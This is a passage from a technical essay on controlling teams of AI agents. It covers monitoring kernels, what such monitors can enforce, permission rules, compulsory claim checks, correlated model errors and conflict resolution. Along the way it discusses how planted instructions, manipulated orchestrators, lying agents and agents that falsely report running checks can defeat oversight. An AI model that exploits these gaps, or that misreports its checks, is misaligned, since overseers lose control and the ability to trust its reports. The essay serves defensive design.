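h(i) = SHA256( h(i−1) ‖ R(i) )

Here R(i) is the new record, h(i−1) is the fingerprint of the previous entry, ‖ joins the two, and SHA256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Altering an old record changes every fingerprint after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues advise keeping a protected copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere or signing the entries. Because the version of the rules is on record, an auditor can also rerun an old decision under the rules that applied at the time.

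### What watching and halting can achieve

The theory behind such kernels is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt a program makes to use data. He required the checking mechanism to run on every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

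Kernels for agents can fail on all three. A tool may do more than the request shows, for example by starting a second program that reads other files. *AgentKernel* therefore proposes that the operating system restrict the tool, and everything it starts, to a fixed list of files and network addresses set in advance. This mechanism is built into Linux but is less available on macOS and Windows. The same paper criticises the scheduler AIOS because agents hosted in its server share memory with the kernel and can bypass the kernel's checks.

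The size requirement may be the hardest to meet. The Arbiter-K prototype has 28,914 lines of code. AgentKernel relies on a remote identity registry, a local kernel, part of the operating system and two language-model classifiers, and its designers admit that this is a lot to trust. A kernel that guards only the register could be far smaller, which is a good reason to start with one dangerous action instead of governing everything.

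Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a bad one, it can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. It can't enforce a rule that something good eventually happens.

To see why, write a run as a sequence of steps s(1), s(2), s(3) and so on. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation:

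if a run breaks the rule, there is some i such that every run beginning with s(1), …, s(i) also breaks it.

The monitor can halt the program just before the step that would break the rule. It can enforce "No filing without approval" this way, because an unapproved filing breaks the rule whatever happens afterwards. It can't enforce "Every job ends with a report", because however long the agents have taken, they could still finish, so there is no step at which the rule is definitely broken. Halting the agents would only ensure that no report appears.

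The table applies this test to rules that the team's designer might want.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by halting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sender files reports | Yes | The kernel knows who is asking before the filing happens |
| A person approves every filing beforehand | Yes | The log shows whether the approval exists |
| A job uses at most 60 searches | Yes | The kernel can count them and refuse the next |
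| Jobs cost less than $5 on average | No, but it can cap each job at $5 | Later cheap jobs can make up for an expensive one |
| Every job ends with a report | No | An unfinished job could still finish |
| The client receives the report within 24 hours | No | Halting the agents doesn't stop the clock |
| Confidential notes don't influence the public report | No, but it can bar any agent that has opened the notes from writing the report | Influence depends on what the agent would have written without the notes, which a single run can't show |
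| The report is true | No | Truth depends on facts outside the run |

The kernel can't enforce the last row's rule against false reports, because it can't see whether a report is true. In two runs, the agents could find the same documents, exchange the same messages and propose the same filing, even though Tarnbrook's accounts are honest in one run and the company has invented a customer in the other. The report would be true in the first run and false in the second, but the kernel would have to make the same decision in both. The designer can only replace truth with something the kernel can check, such as "every figure matches a record from the official filings". This check would at least catch a figure that the agents invented, though how useful such checks are is a separate question.

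When a rule requires something to happen, the designer can set a deadline and have the kernel act if it is missed. For example, if no report exists after 24 hours, the kernel can email the client to say that the report is late. This goes beyond Schneider's monitor, which can only halt the program it watches, but it guarantees only that the email is sent, not that the report is written.

### Four designs and their results

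A kernel that refused every action would never break a safety rule, so the share of unsafe actions a design stops means little without the share of legitimate actions it holds up. Of four recent designs, only Arbiter-K and VeriWeave Govern come with measurements of both.

| Design | Test | Unsafe actions stopped | Legitimate actions held up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArbiterOS (2025), Xu and colleagues | None | No figure | No figure | No measurement |
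| Arbiter-K (April 2026), Wen and colleagues | Replay of recorded steps on two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot | 92.95% on OpenClaw, 94.20% on NanoBot | 35 of 312 on OpenClaw; inconsistent figures for NanoBot | No measurement |
| AgentKernel (September 2026), *AgentKernel* | None | No figure | No figure | No measurement |
| VeriWeave Govern (September 2026), Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | 60,000 synthetic cases and 150 with human labels | All, in both sets | 30 of 80 in the human-labelled set | 10.42 ms on average |

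ArbiterOS gives every step of an agent's work a type, such as generating text, verifying something or calling a tool, and the kernel enforces rules about which type may follow which. In one example, an agent can call the payments tool only immediately after a successful check of the transaction limit. This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and Xu and colleagues argue that an organisation could prove mathematically that the kernel upholds it. Rules that depend on history or time, such as a limit of one call every five seconds, are left for future work, although the team's limit of one filing per job would be such a rule.

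In their perspective paper, Xu and colleagues describe a reference implementation as the next step. They mention a 15% delay only as an illustration of adding a 50-millisecond check and a 10-millisecond log entry to a 400-millisecond call.

Arbiter-K builds on the same idea and adds the labels described above. It rates each proposed action for confidentiality, trustworthiness and risk. For example, the kernel blocks a command that would send a password file to an unknown website, because it combines highly confidential data with an untrustworthy destination.

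Wen and colleagues tested Arbiter-K on 1,914 unsafe steps from recorded attacks that had succeeded. They replayed each attack up to the unsafe step and checked whether the system blocked that step. OpenClaw blocked 6.17% of the steps with its own rules and 92.95% with Arbiter-K added. NanoBot went from 1.41% to 94.20%. The starting rates are probably low partly because the test used attacks that had already worked somewhere.

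On OpenClaw, the combined system blocked 35 of 312 legitimate steps, up from 22 with OpenClaw's rules alone. Most of the additional mistakes involved handing work to another session, changing calendars or sending external messages. Teams of agents do these things constantly, so the system might block a larger share of their legitimate steps than the average. For NanoBot, the paper's text implies that Arbiter-K blocked 2 of 194 legitimate steps, while its table implies about 11.

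The paper also reports that a policy called the unary gate, which presumably judges each action by its own ratings, stopped 93.0% of the unsafe steps on its own. Tracking how data flows from one step to the next therefore seems to have added little on this test, though it might matter more against attacks designed to get past the unary gate. Most of the unsafe steps that got through fetched web pages or read files rather than destroying anything.

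When Arbiter-K blocks a step, it can return the reason to the agent instead of ending the session. Wen and colleagues calculate that this would preserve between 58% and 74% of the tokens in a full run, while the explanation would use 250 to 300 tokens. But the calculation uses replays that stop at the blocked step, so it doesn't show whether the agent would finish its task or try another way to do the same harm. The paper doesn't measure delay either. It mentions an overhead of about 15 seconds per skill, but this seems to refer to existing defences.

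VeriWeave Govern was built more to enforce office procedures than to stop attacks on computers. Its rules can require particular types of evidence, such as an approved change ticket, and ten weaker documents can't replace a missing ticket. A statistical model scores whether each document is current, signed and from a proper source, but fixed rules determine the final decision. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues switched off the evidence requirement, the system wrongly allowed 28.7% of all synthetic cases.

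With every part switched on, the system wrongly allowed none of the 60,000 synthetic cases. This is limited evidence, because the correct answers came from a program that follows the same principles as the system. The other 150 cases are more informative, because two people labelled them without seeing the system's decisions. They agreed on every case, and would have allowed 80 of the actions, sent 20 to review and refused 50.

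VeriWeave Govern allowed none of the 70 actions that should have been stopped or reviewed. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be around 4%. It also sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions (37.5%) to a person. The paper gives this rate as 20% because it divides by all 150 cases. Two general-purpose rule engines, OPA and Cedar, had the same scores when they ran equivalent policies, so the wording of the rules probably mattered more than the engine.

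The average delay of 10.42 milliseconds is for four simultaneous requests. With 32, 95% of the answers arrived within 109 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for a job that takes an agent several minutes, but waiting for a reviewer is not.

AgentKernel has the broadest design, with cryptographic identities, filters on incoming text, labels on stored memories and restrictions inside the operating system. Its designers say its basic rule checks take less than a millisecond, but they give no measurement and say tests under realistic conditions are still pending.

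### Permissions that the parts share

A rule from *AgentKernel* is useful even without the rest of the design. When several parties set permissions for an agent, the agent holds only those that all of them grant:

S(effective) = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context)

The symbol ∩ means "what the sets have in common". In the invented team, suppose Tarnbrook's report is for a client who wants no public entry, and that the operator has given the sender access to payroll data by mistake.

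| Permission | Developer | Operator | Context of this job | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shared folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email the client | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File in the register | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete a register entry | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read payroll data | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The operator's mistake has no effect because the developer never granted access to payroll data. If one party's approval were enough, the sender would have all five permissions.

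The same rule applies to workflows that combine several skills, where it causes problems. Suppose the collecting skill is allowed to search the web, read company filings and write to the shared folder, while the filing skill is allowed to read the shared folder, email the client and file in the register. The two skills have no permissions in common, so a workflow that combines them isn't allowed to do anything. If the designer also lets the collecting skill read the shared folder, the workflow is allowed only to read that folder.

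Strictness is justified here because a malicious web page could otherwise steer a workflow that can access the register. But *AgentKernel* also claims that orchestrators can freely chain tools under this rule, which is hard to reconcile with skills that do different things. For the company reports, it makes more sense to leave collecting and filing with separate agents, each with its own permissions, and have the kernel check what passes between them.

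In AgentKernel, an agent that creates another agent can pass on only permissions from its own maximum set. An orchestrator that creates the sender must therefore have permission to file in its own set. This is risky because the orchestrator reads text from every other agent and so has many chances to encounter a planted instruction. Even if the operator forbids the orchestrator to file anything itself, a manipulated orchestrator could still create a second sender. It is safer for the operator to set up the sender directly.

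### Rules for messages between agents

ArbiterOS governs the steps within one agent. Xu and colleagues leave communication between agents to a future extension called the "Social Core". Giving each of the four agents its own kernel would not be enough, because steps that are each permitted can together produce a bad result. The premature filing under free coordination happened this way, when the sender misunderstood the writer's label "final draft".

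To prevent this, the designer has to treat each message as an action that passes through a shared kernel. Shared files count as messages too. The kernel then needs several things that a kernel for one agent can do without:

- It must attach the author's identity to each message. In AgentKernel, the kernel holds the keys that prove an agent's identity, and the agent never sees them.
- Some messages need a type with a fixed meaning. "Ready to file" could be a type that only the writer may use, and only once the log contains the analyst's result. The name of a file would then have no effect.
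- Labels must travel with the content. If the analyst summarises a web page for the writer, the writer's draft has to inherit the page's label, or untrusted material would lose its label just by passing through another agent.
- The kernel must check who is behind a request. Otherwise the collector, which may not file reports, could get one filed by asking the sender.
- Limits must apply to the team as a whole. With a separate limit of 60 searches per agent, three searching agents could run 180.

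Arbiter-K and AgentKernel already enforce some rules of this kind. In Arbiter-K, Wen and colleagues make handing over a task a distinct type of step, which the kernel logs. AgentKernel keeps each agent's memory private unless someone authorises sharing. Neither paper shows how well this works for a team. None of these rules could stop the analyst from writing something false in a message it is allowed to send.

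### Whether better models make the kernel unnecessary

Xu and colleagues maintain that a kernel is necessary, though some people expect sufficiently capable models to follow rules reliably enough without one. They argue that a model's reliability is always a matter of probability, while some guarantees have to hold whatever the model does. Their examples are an outside service that fails, a $5 spending limit, and an auditor who wants proof that a check took place.

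The failed service is the weakest example, since a good model can often find a way around one. The spending limit is better, because a kernel can cut an agent off at exactly $5 even if the agent has lost count. The audit is the most convincing, because even a very capable agent can say it ran a check when it didn't, and a log kept by a separate program provides evidence of whether it did.

Rare failures also add up. If the sender breaks a filing rule once in 10,000 reports and the firm files 200 reports a day, it can expect a violation every 50 days. A better model would break the rule less often, but a correct kernel would prevent this violation altogether. The case for a kernel is stronger when attacks are possible. As *AgentKernel* argues, when a model checks its own actions, a single planted instruction can defeat the check along with everything else.

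However, the guarantee covers only the rule as somebody wrote it, and nobody foresees every case. VeriWeave Govern therefore sends unknown types of action to a person. This default helps, since the system wrongly allowed 12.8% of the synthetic cases without it. But it can't catch a familiar action that is harmful for an unfamiliar reason, such as the filing based on the wrong Tarnbrook's accounts, which all three of the team's rules would allow. *AgentKernel* states that it does not protect against poor decisions that comply with the rules. More capable agents may make this problem worse, because they could find more ways to reach a forbidden result through permitted steps.

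Strict rules also get in the way of useful work. If the firm produces 80 sound reports a week and the kernel sends 30 of them to a person for ten minutes each, that person spends five hours a week approving reports that had nothing wrong with them. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that such a load leads people to approve reports without checking them or to bypass the system, so the rule no longer protects anything.

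Their results also contain the best evidence for relying on a model. Gemma 4 31B, an openly available language model from Google, matched the human labels in 146 of the 150 cases, compared with 120 for VeriWeave Govern. Like VeriWeave Govern, it didn't allow anything it should have stopped. In three of its four errors, it recommended review where the human label was to refuse, and in the other, it sent an acceptable action to review.

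This suggests that a model can judge ordinary cases better than a fixed set of rules. It doesn't show that the model would resist manipulation, because Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran their attacks, such as forged signatures and contradictory evidence, only in the synthetic test, which wasn't run on Gemma. The result also comes from a single run of one model.

To use a model's judgement without giving up the guarantee, the designer can let the model escalate a filing that the rules would allow, but never approve one that they would stop. This won't reduce the number of unnecessary reviews. To do that, the designer has to change the rules, and can use the log to decide where to start. If reviewers have approved every employee count from a trade magazine for three months, the designer could limit the rule on the origin of figures to financial figures. A person would have decided to relax the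 old rule, and the kernel would still enforce the new one without exception.

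## Requiring claims to be checked before other agents use them

The rules for filing apply at the end of the job. By then, a wrong revenue figure may already have shaped the analyst's view of Tarnbrook and half of the writer's draft. A compulsory check applies earlier, before other agents may use a claim. The kernel can enforce this by holding each new claim in an area that only the checker can read, and moving it to the shared folder once the checker approves it.

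This guarantees that a check ran on the current version of the claim, with its source attached, but not that the check reached the right verdict. Wrong verdicts seem to be at least as common as missing checks. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into types. Problems with verification made up 23.5% of all failures. Missing or incomplete checks accounted for 8.2%, incorrect checks for 9.1%, and runs that ended too early for the rest. A kernel that forces every check to run would help with missing or incomplete checks but not with incorrect ones. Many of the checks were superficial. In one case, agents that wrote a chess program confirmed that the code compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

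Cemri and colleagues also tried some fixes. They changed ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, so that work continued until a supervising agent confirmed that it satisfied the reviews. ChatDev then completed 13 of 32 programming tasks (40.6%), up from 8 (25.0%), but with so few tasks the improvement could be due to chance. Changes to another framework, AG2, had mixed results.

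### Five choices for each check

The designer has to decide which claims need checking, who or what checks them, against what evidence and at what point in the job, and what happens when a claim fails.

Suppose the Tarnbrook report contains 20 claims. The registration number should be checked first, because if the agents have the wrong company, everything else is wrong too. Financial figures and allegations such as the lawsuit come next, since clients act on them. The year Tarnbrook moved offices could probably go unchecked.

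The kernel can only hold back claims it identifies as claims. Filing requires a source record for each figure, and the designer can extend this requirement to every claim and have each record include the exact passage. Code will still miss a sentence such as "Tarnbrook depends heavily on one customer" if the writer adds it to the draft without a record, so a model or a person has to look for such sentences.

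The checker should compare a claim with evidence that the claim's author didn't write. If it compares an analyst's figure with the analyst's own summary of the annual report, it will miss any mistake in the summary.

Waiting for the draft before checking claims means fewer checks, but by then other agents have built on the mistakes. If the collector produces 200 claims and only 20 reach the report, checking every claim on arrival takes ten times as many checks as checking only those 20. A compromise is to check a claim when another agent first asks for it. Until it is checked, other agents can see, for example, that a revenue figure has been found, and can look for a second source, but can't see the figure.

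When a claim fails a check, the kernel can return it to its author, drop it, or send it to a person. The job should stop if the registration number fails, but if the employee count fails, the team can report that it found no reliable figure.

### Code, sources, models and people

| Checker | Example | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run by code | The regional revenues add up to the total | Figures that add up but are wrong | Almost nothing once someone has written the test |
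| Lookup in a source | The annual report gives revenue of 40 million | A source that is false, outdated or about another company | Low if the source is easy to reach |
| Second model | The quoted passage supports the claim about one large customer | Mistakes that both models make | At least one more model call |
| Human | The lawsuit is serious enough to mention | Errors that a tired or hurried reader overlooks | Several minutes per claim |

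An agent's arguments can't change the result of a check run by code, but the check may measure the wrong thing. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined language models that turn a description of a planning problem into equations and a program that solves them. The usual test compares the program's result with the known best value. Among outputs that passed this test, up to 31.1% still misrepresented the problem, depending on the model. For example, a model may write "at most two" where the description requires exactly two. If the best solution to the test case happens to use two, the result matches and the error stays hidden until someone runs the program on other data.

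A lookup is only as reliable as its source, and agents can influence some sources. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately creates this problem. One of six agents spreads a fabricated claim, and the others can search a simulated web. That web didn't mention the made-up people or things until the fabricator started work, so a search can return the fabrication itself as evidence for the claim. For the company reports, the designer can avoid this by limiting lookups to official filings and court records, which the team's agents can't edit.

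A second model is the most flexible automatic checker, because it can check whether a passage supports a conclusion. It may work better when given a narrow task. Li and colleagues compared a single checker with a group of specialized checkers that separately examined the goal, the variables, the constraints and the code. The specialized checkers raised fewer false alarms on 484 correct examples and were better at detecting errors in real model outputs, although Li and colleagues were testing their own design.

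People can check almost any kind of claim, but they don't have time to check many. If 80 reports a week each contain 20 claims, checking them all at three minutes per claim would take 80 hours. It makes more sense for a person to check only the claims that failed a quicker check or that no quicker check covers.

### What one check achieves, and what a second adds

Suppose each of the 20 claims is wrong with probability 0.10, and that errors in different claims are unrelated. The chance that the report contains at least one error is then

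1 − (1 − 0.10)^20 = 0.88, or 88%.

If a team uses 20 claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a check that catches 75% of errors leaves each claim with a 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 chance of being wrong and missed. If the team corrects or removes every error the check catches, the chance that at least one remains falls to 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. A second check that also catches 75% of errors, and misses them independently of the first, lowers it to about 12%.

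Two checks rarely miss errors independently, though. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) gives a formula for an author's errors and a checker's misses that also works for two checkers. If each misses a wrong claim with probability m, both miss it with probability

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 the misses are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 both checks miss exactly the same errors.

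| Checks | Errors left per report, on average | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 88% |
| One | 0.5 | 40% |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 0.125 | 12% |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 0.31 | 27% |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 0.5 | 40% |

In the last row, the second check takes as much work as the first and adds nothing. As a warning, Banu cites older work on ordinary software, in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently for the same task failed on the same inputs substantially more often than expected by chance.

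Checks also stop correct claims. An average report has 18 correct claims out of 20, so one check with a false-alarm rate of 5% holds up 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 of them. The same check stops 1.5 wrong claims, but it would also hold up at least one claim in 64% of the reports in which all 20 are right.

The second check looks worse on this measure. If its false alarms and misses are unrelated to those of the first, it receives on average about 17 correct claims and half a wrong one per report. It stops about 0.86 correct claims and 0.38 wrong ones per report, so roughly 70% of the claims it stops are correct. The second check may still be worthwhile before a filing that is hard to withdraw, but hardly for an internal note.

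### A limit on how far errors multiply

Banu also derives a limit on the errors of a whole team. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job and make an error in it with probability p. The errors are independent, and the result fails if even one of them survives. All parts are correct with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Dividing by p, the chance that one agent fails at one part, gives what Banu calls the error amplification factor:

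A = P(failure) / p ≤ n

Now add a central reviewer who detects each error with probability d. An error survives only if it occurs and the reviewer misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). Putting this in place of p gives

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n ≤ np(1 − d), and so A ≤ n(1 − d)

If each claim in the company report counts as one part, the factor is at most 20 without a check and at most 5 with a check that catches 75% of errors. The exact factors are 8.8 and 4.0.

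Banu assumes independence throughout, but only the exact formulas require it. The limits hold even when errors are related, as long as d is the reviewer's real detection rate for the errors this team makes. The 88% figure does depend on independence. If the 20 claims all came from one document and were either all right or all wrong, only 10% of reports would contain an error, but every claim in those reports would be wrong.

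The theorem divides the failure rate of the whole job by the failure rate of a single part. This ratio grows with the number of parts that have to be right, not the number of agents, though the theorem is easily misread as a result about teams. One agent that did all 20 parts with the same error rate would fail as often as 20 agents, so there is reason to check claims however many agents produce them.

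As support, Banu cites the Google experiment on team arrangements, which reported figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. He warns against inferring n or d from these figures but still treats them as ratios of failure rates, although they are estimates of extra work. Neither could be the theorem's A anyway, since Banu notes that most of the teams had three agents, which would limit A to at most 3. The actual ratios of failure rates were too close together to show much about the value of a reviewer.

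### How often models make the same mistake

The value of adding a second model to check a claim depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the model that made the claim. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

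Using a checker from a different company helps only a little, since two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Accuracy had a stronger effect than company in one of the two collections, and more accurate models shared more of their mistakes in both. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one may therefore reduce the number of missed errors, but a larger share of the remaining misses will probably be mistakes the checker shares with the model that made the claim.

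*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. Weaker models in the group probably explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model, but the shared errors explain why having 15 voters didn't help.

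These percentages only cover cases in which both models are wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and approves a claim if the answers match. Suppose it also gets wrong half of the questions the author got wrong. With 60% agreement on errors, it would approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the author's mistakes. With 87%, it would approve about 44%. Open questions allow more wrong answers than multiple-choice tests do, so the share could be lower for company reports. It could also be higher, because both models may read the same misleading page.

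Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, and so overrated models that were less accurate than itself. It also marked down better models on questions it couldn't answer correctly. In a team, a weak checker therefore both misses errors and rejects good work by a stronger author.

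### How false claims spread between agents

Two experiments from 2026 show what happens when agents use each other's claims without a compulsory check. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) had five agents work out where an object ended up after several moves. No agent had seen every move, but there was always a group of three who together had enough information. Each team was made up of copies of one model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. When all the agents were honest, a majority found the right location in 72.5% of runs. When one agent with key evidence lied, the figure fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failed runs with a liar, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the group reached no conclusion.

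The lie persisted after the liar left the discussion, because honest agents went on repeating it. When a faulty agent is removed, the kernel therefore also has to withdraw the agent's claims and everything that other agents derived from them. It can do this only if each record lists the claims it depends on.

Yan and colleagues also added observers who had seen none of the moves. The observers made false majorities less common, but they didn't help the group find the truth more often. This is roughly what one would expect, because a checker with no evidence beyond the discussion can make a team more hesitant but can't supply the missing fact.

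Claims in a company report are easier to check than those in the experiment, because the checker can usually open a filing, whereas no agent in the experiment could look up where the object was. The models also used little or no extended reasoning, and might do better with more. But a team that refused every claim that only one agent could support would often have nothing to report. In the experiment, before the agents exchanged any information, over three quarters of their answers were "unknown".

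False claims also spread when no agent is trying to deceive the others. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* by giving false passages to some agents in teams of three. They compared each team's debate with a simple vote among three copies of the same model that had read the same passages but didn't talk to each other. This control separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having three answers.

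With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes convinced agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or three agents had read the false passage, debate often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. The misinformed agents disagreed with the others more often and had more influence when they spoke last, but they weren't unusually persuasive.

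Becker and colleagues then added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and for two of the models it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 and 8 points. They attribute this to the agents having already stated their solutions before the verifier ran. Their explanation supports checking claims before other agents see them, but they did not test an earlier verifier.

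A much simpler measure, adding a sentence to the prompt to warn that the extra information might be unreliable, worked better. It raised the accuracy of votes by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage, and it didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The experiment used three open models and only the passages that had proved most misleading, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the warning takes almost no effort to add, and the designer of the company-report team could include it in every agent's prompt. It can't replace the compulsory check, because agents can ignore it.

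When agents review a claim together, they can lose a correct minority view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which this happened after agents criticised each other's views. It is safer for a checker to give its verdict before it sees anyone else's.

### Failing checks in the logs

The kernel logs every check, so the designer can look for signs that the checks have stopped working. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system appear trustworthy. A log full of completed checks could easily have that effect.

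The simplest sign that a check has stopped working is that it approves nearly every claim. With the rates used above, the check should reject 1.5 wrong claims and 0.9 correct ones per report, or 12% of all claims. Over 50 reports, that is 120 rejections out of 1,000 claims. Suppose the log contains only ten. The analyst may have improved, but even if every claim were correct, false alarms should have produced about 50 rejections. Either the checker now raises far fewer false alarms, or it is approving nearly everything, including wrong claims.

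The designer can test how well the check detects errors by planting some. The designer takes 40 claims that are known to be correct, changes a figure or a name in each, and sends them through the check without telling the checker. If it catches 30, its detection rate is probably between 60% and 86%. If it catches four, the approvals in the log are very weak evidence that the claims are correct. Li and colleagues used a fuller version of this test, with 484 correct examples to count false alarms, 1,266 with planted errors, and 6,292 real outputs that experts had labelled. The real outputs matter because planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own. The kernel has to remove the planted claims afterwards so that they don't end up in the reports.

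Repeated rejections can also let a wrong claim through. For example, the checker might reject "Tarnbrook's revenue was 44 million", then "Revenue reached about 44 million", and then approve "Revenue is reported at 44 million", with the same magazine article attached each time. If the checker misses a wrong claim 25% of the time and judges each attempt independently, the claim has a 58% chance of getting through within three attempts. A kernel can easily limit this by refusing to run the check again unless the author attaches a new source or changes the value, and by sending the claim to a person after the second failure. Without such a limit, an author and a checker that disagree can also use up the job's budget without producing a report.

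A checker that repeats the author's reasoning is harder to notice, because its verdicts may be long and sound careful. Becker and colleagues cite an example from digital forensics by Trivedi, in which an examiner's interpretation rested on a false assumption about how Windows records file access. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the knowledge to object. In the company-report team, the log might show that the checker never opened the annual report, or that its explanation reuses whole phrases from the analyst's note. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a related failure in a chain of forecasting agents, where the later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

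The kernel can make this kind of copying harder by withholding the analyst's note and figure from the checker. The checker receives only the question, "What was Tarnbrook's revenue in the last financial year?", and the annual report. It has to return a number and the passage that contains it, and ordinary code compares the number with the analyst's. The checker can still misread the table the same way the analyst did, but it can no longer agree with a figure just because the analyst explained it well.

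## Resolving conflicts between agents automatically

A checker that can't see the analyst's figure will sometimes return a different one, such as revenue of 40 million when the analyst has 44 million. The system then needs a way to decide which number the writer may use. Agents can also conflict when none of them has made a mistake, for example when two save changes to the same file. A team that runs unattended needs a method for resolving each kind of conflict before it arises.

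| Conflict | Example in the company-report team | Suitable method | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents overwrite the same record | The analyst and the writer both save the Tarnbrook report | Lock or version check | Whether the saved text is right |
| Agents assert contradictory facts | Revenue is 40 million or 44 million | Strength of evidence, then date, then a model or a person | Whether the best source is wrong |
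| Agents want the same limited resource | Three agents want the last two searches | Fixed priority, rotation or lottery | Whether the searches are worth making |
| Agents pursue incompatible goals | The writer wants to name a customer, and the sender wants to protect the customer's privacy | Safety rule, then negotiation, a set procedure or an arbiter agent | Whether the compromise is a good one |

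One dispute can involve several of these. If the analyst and the checker take turns changing the revenue figure in the report, a version check ensures that each has seen the other's change but doesn't stop them, so they also need a rule about evidence.

### Locks and version checks

A lock gives one agent the sole right to change a record. The writer requests the lock on the Tarnbrook report from the kernel, edits the report, saves it and releases the lock. If the analyst requests the lock in the meantime, it has to wait. The lock needs an expiry time, because an agent that crashes would otherwise hold it indefinitely. Agents hold locks for longer than ordinary software does, since a model may run for minutes before it saves anything. This is probably part of why locks slowed Cursor's twenty coding agents to the pace of two or three.

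A version check lets all agents work at once and detects conflicts only when an agent saves. Suppose the report is at version 7 and lists revenue as 44 million.

1. The analyst and the writer both read version 7.
2. The analyst corrects the revenue to 40 million and submits the report, stating that it worked from version 7. That is still the current version, so the kernel saves the text as version 8.
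3. The writer has added a paragraph about the lawsuit to its own copy of version 7. It submits the whole report, also stating version 7. The current version is now 8, so the kernel refuses.
4. The kernel sends the writer version 8 and marks what changed. The writer puts its paragraph into version 8 and submits again, and the kernel saves version 9, which has both the right figure and the lawsuit.

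Without the check, the writer's copy would have restored the 44 million in the third step, and neither agent would have detected it. The kernel has to compare the versions and save the text as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents could both pass the comparison before either had saved.

The choice between the two methods depends mostly on how long an edit takes. Suppose other agents change the report at random, on average once every ten minutes. An edit that takes t minutes succeeds if nobody else saves in that time, which has probability

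P(success) = e^(−t/10)

A five-minute edit succeeds on 61% of attempts and needs 1.6 attempts on average, but a twenty-minute edit succeeds on only 14%. If every retry takes as long as the first attempt, the longer edit needs about seven attempts, which take about two and a half hours. A lock is better for the longer edit, and splitting the report into sections with their own versions would help with both edits.

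Agents are better than ordinary programs at recovering from a refusal. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, point out that a database cancels a conflicting operation, whereas an agent can look at the other agent's change and work out how to combine it with its own. They present this mainly as a direction for research. They also warn that some actions outside the system take effect immediately and can only be remedied by a further action. Filing in the register is one such action, so the kernel has to run the version check before the filing goes out.

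Before an agent changes a record, the kernel has to check whether anything the agent read has changed since, not just that record. For example, the writer may keep its summary in a separate file that no other agent has touched, but the summary may still quote a revenue figure that the analyst has since corrected elsewhere.

### How much version checks help

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that handles conflicts between agents without their cooperation. The program sits between the agents and their shared records, and it logs which version of each record an agent fetches. When the agent tries to save its work, the program rejects the save if any record in that agent's log has since changed. In a test where agents planned data systems, 590 of 639 saved changes were based on outdated records with this check off, compared with none of 638 with it on.

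Khan also compared S-Bus with two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, set up to run similar checks. In a test that produced 427,308 conflicts, none of the three let an agent silently overwrite another's work. S-Bus was therefore no safer than a database a firm may already have. Khan claims only that it is simpler to operate and better suited to language models.

Within a single step, the log captured only 26.1% of the records that agents used, because agents also used records they had read earlier and still had in their context. Keeping the log for a whole session raises that share, but Khan puts the upper limit below 70%, since agents overstated how many records they had used.

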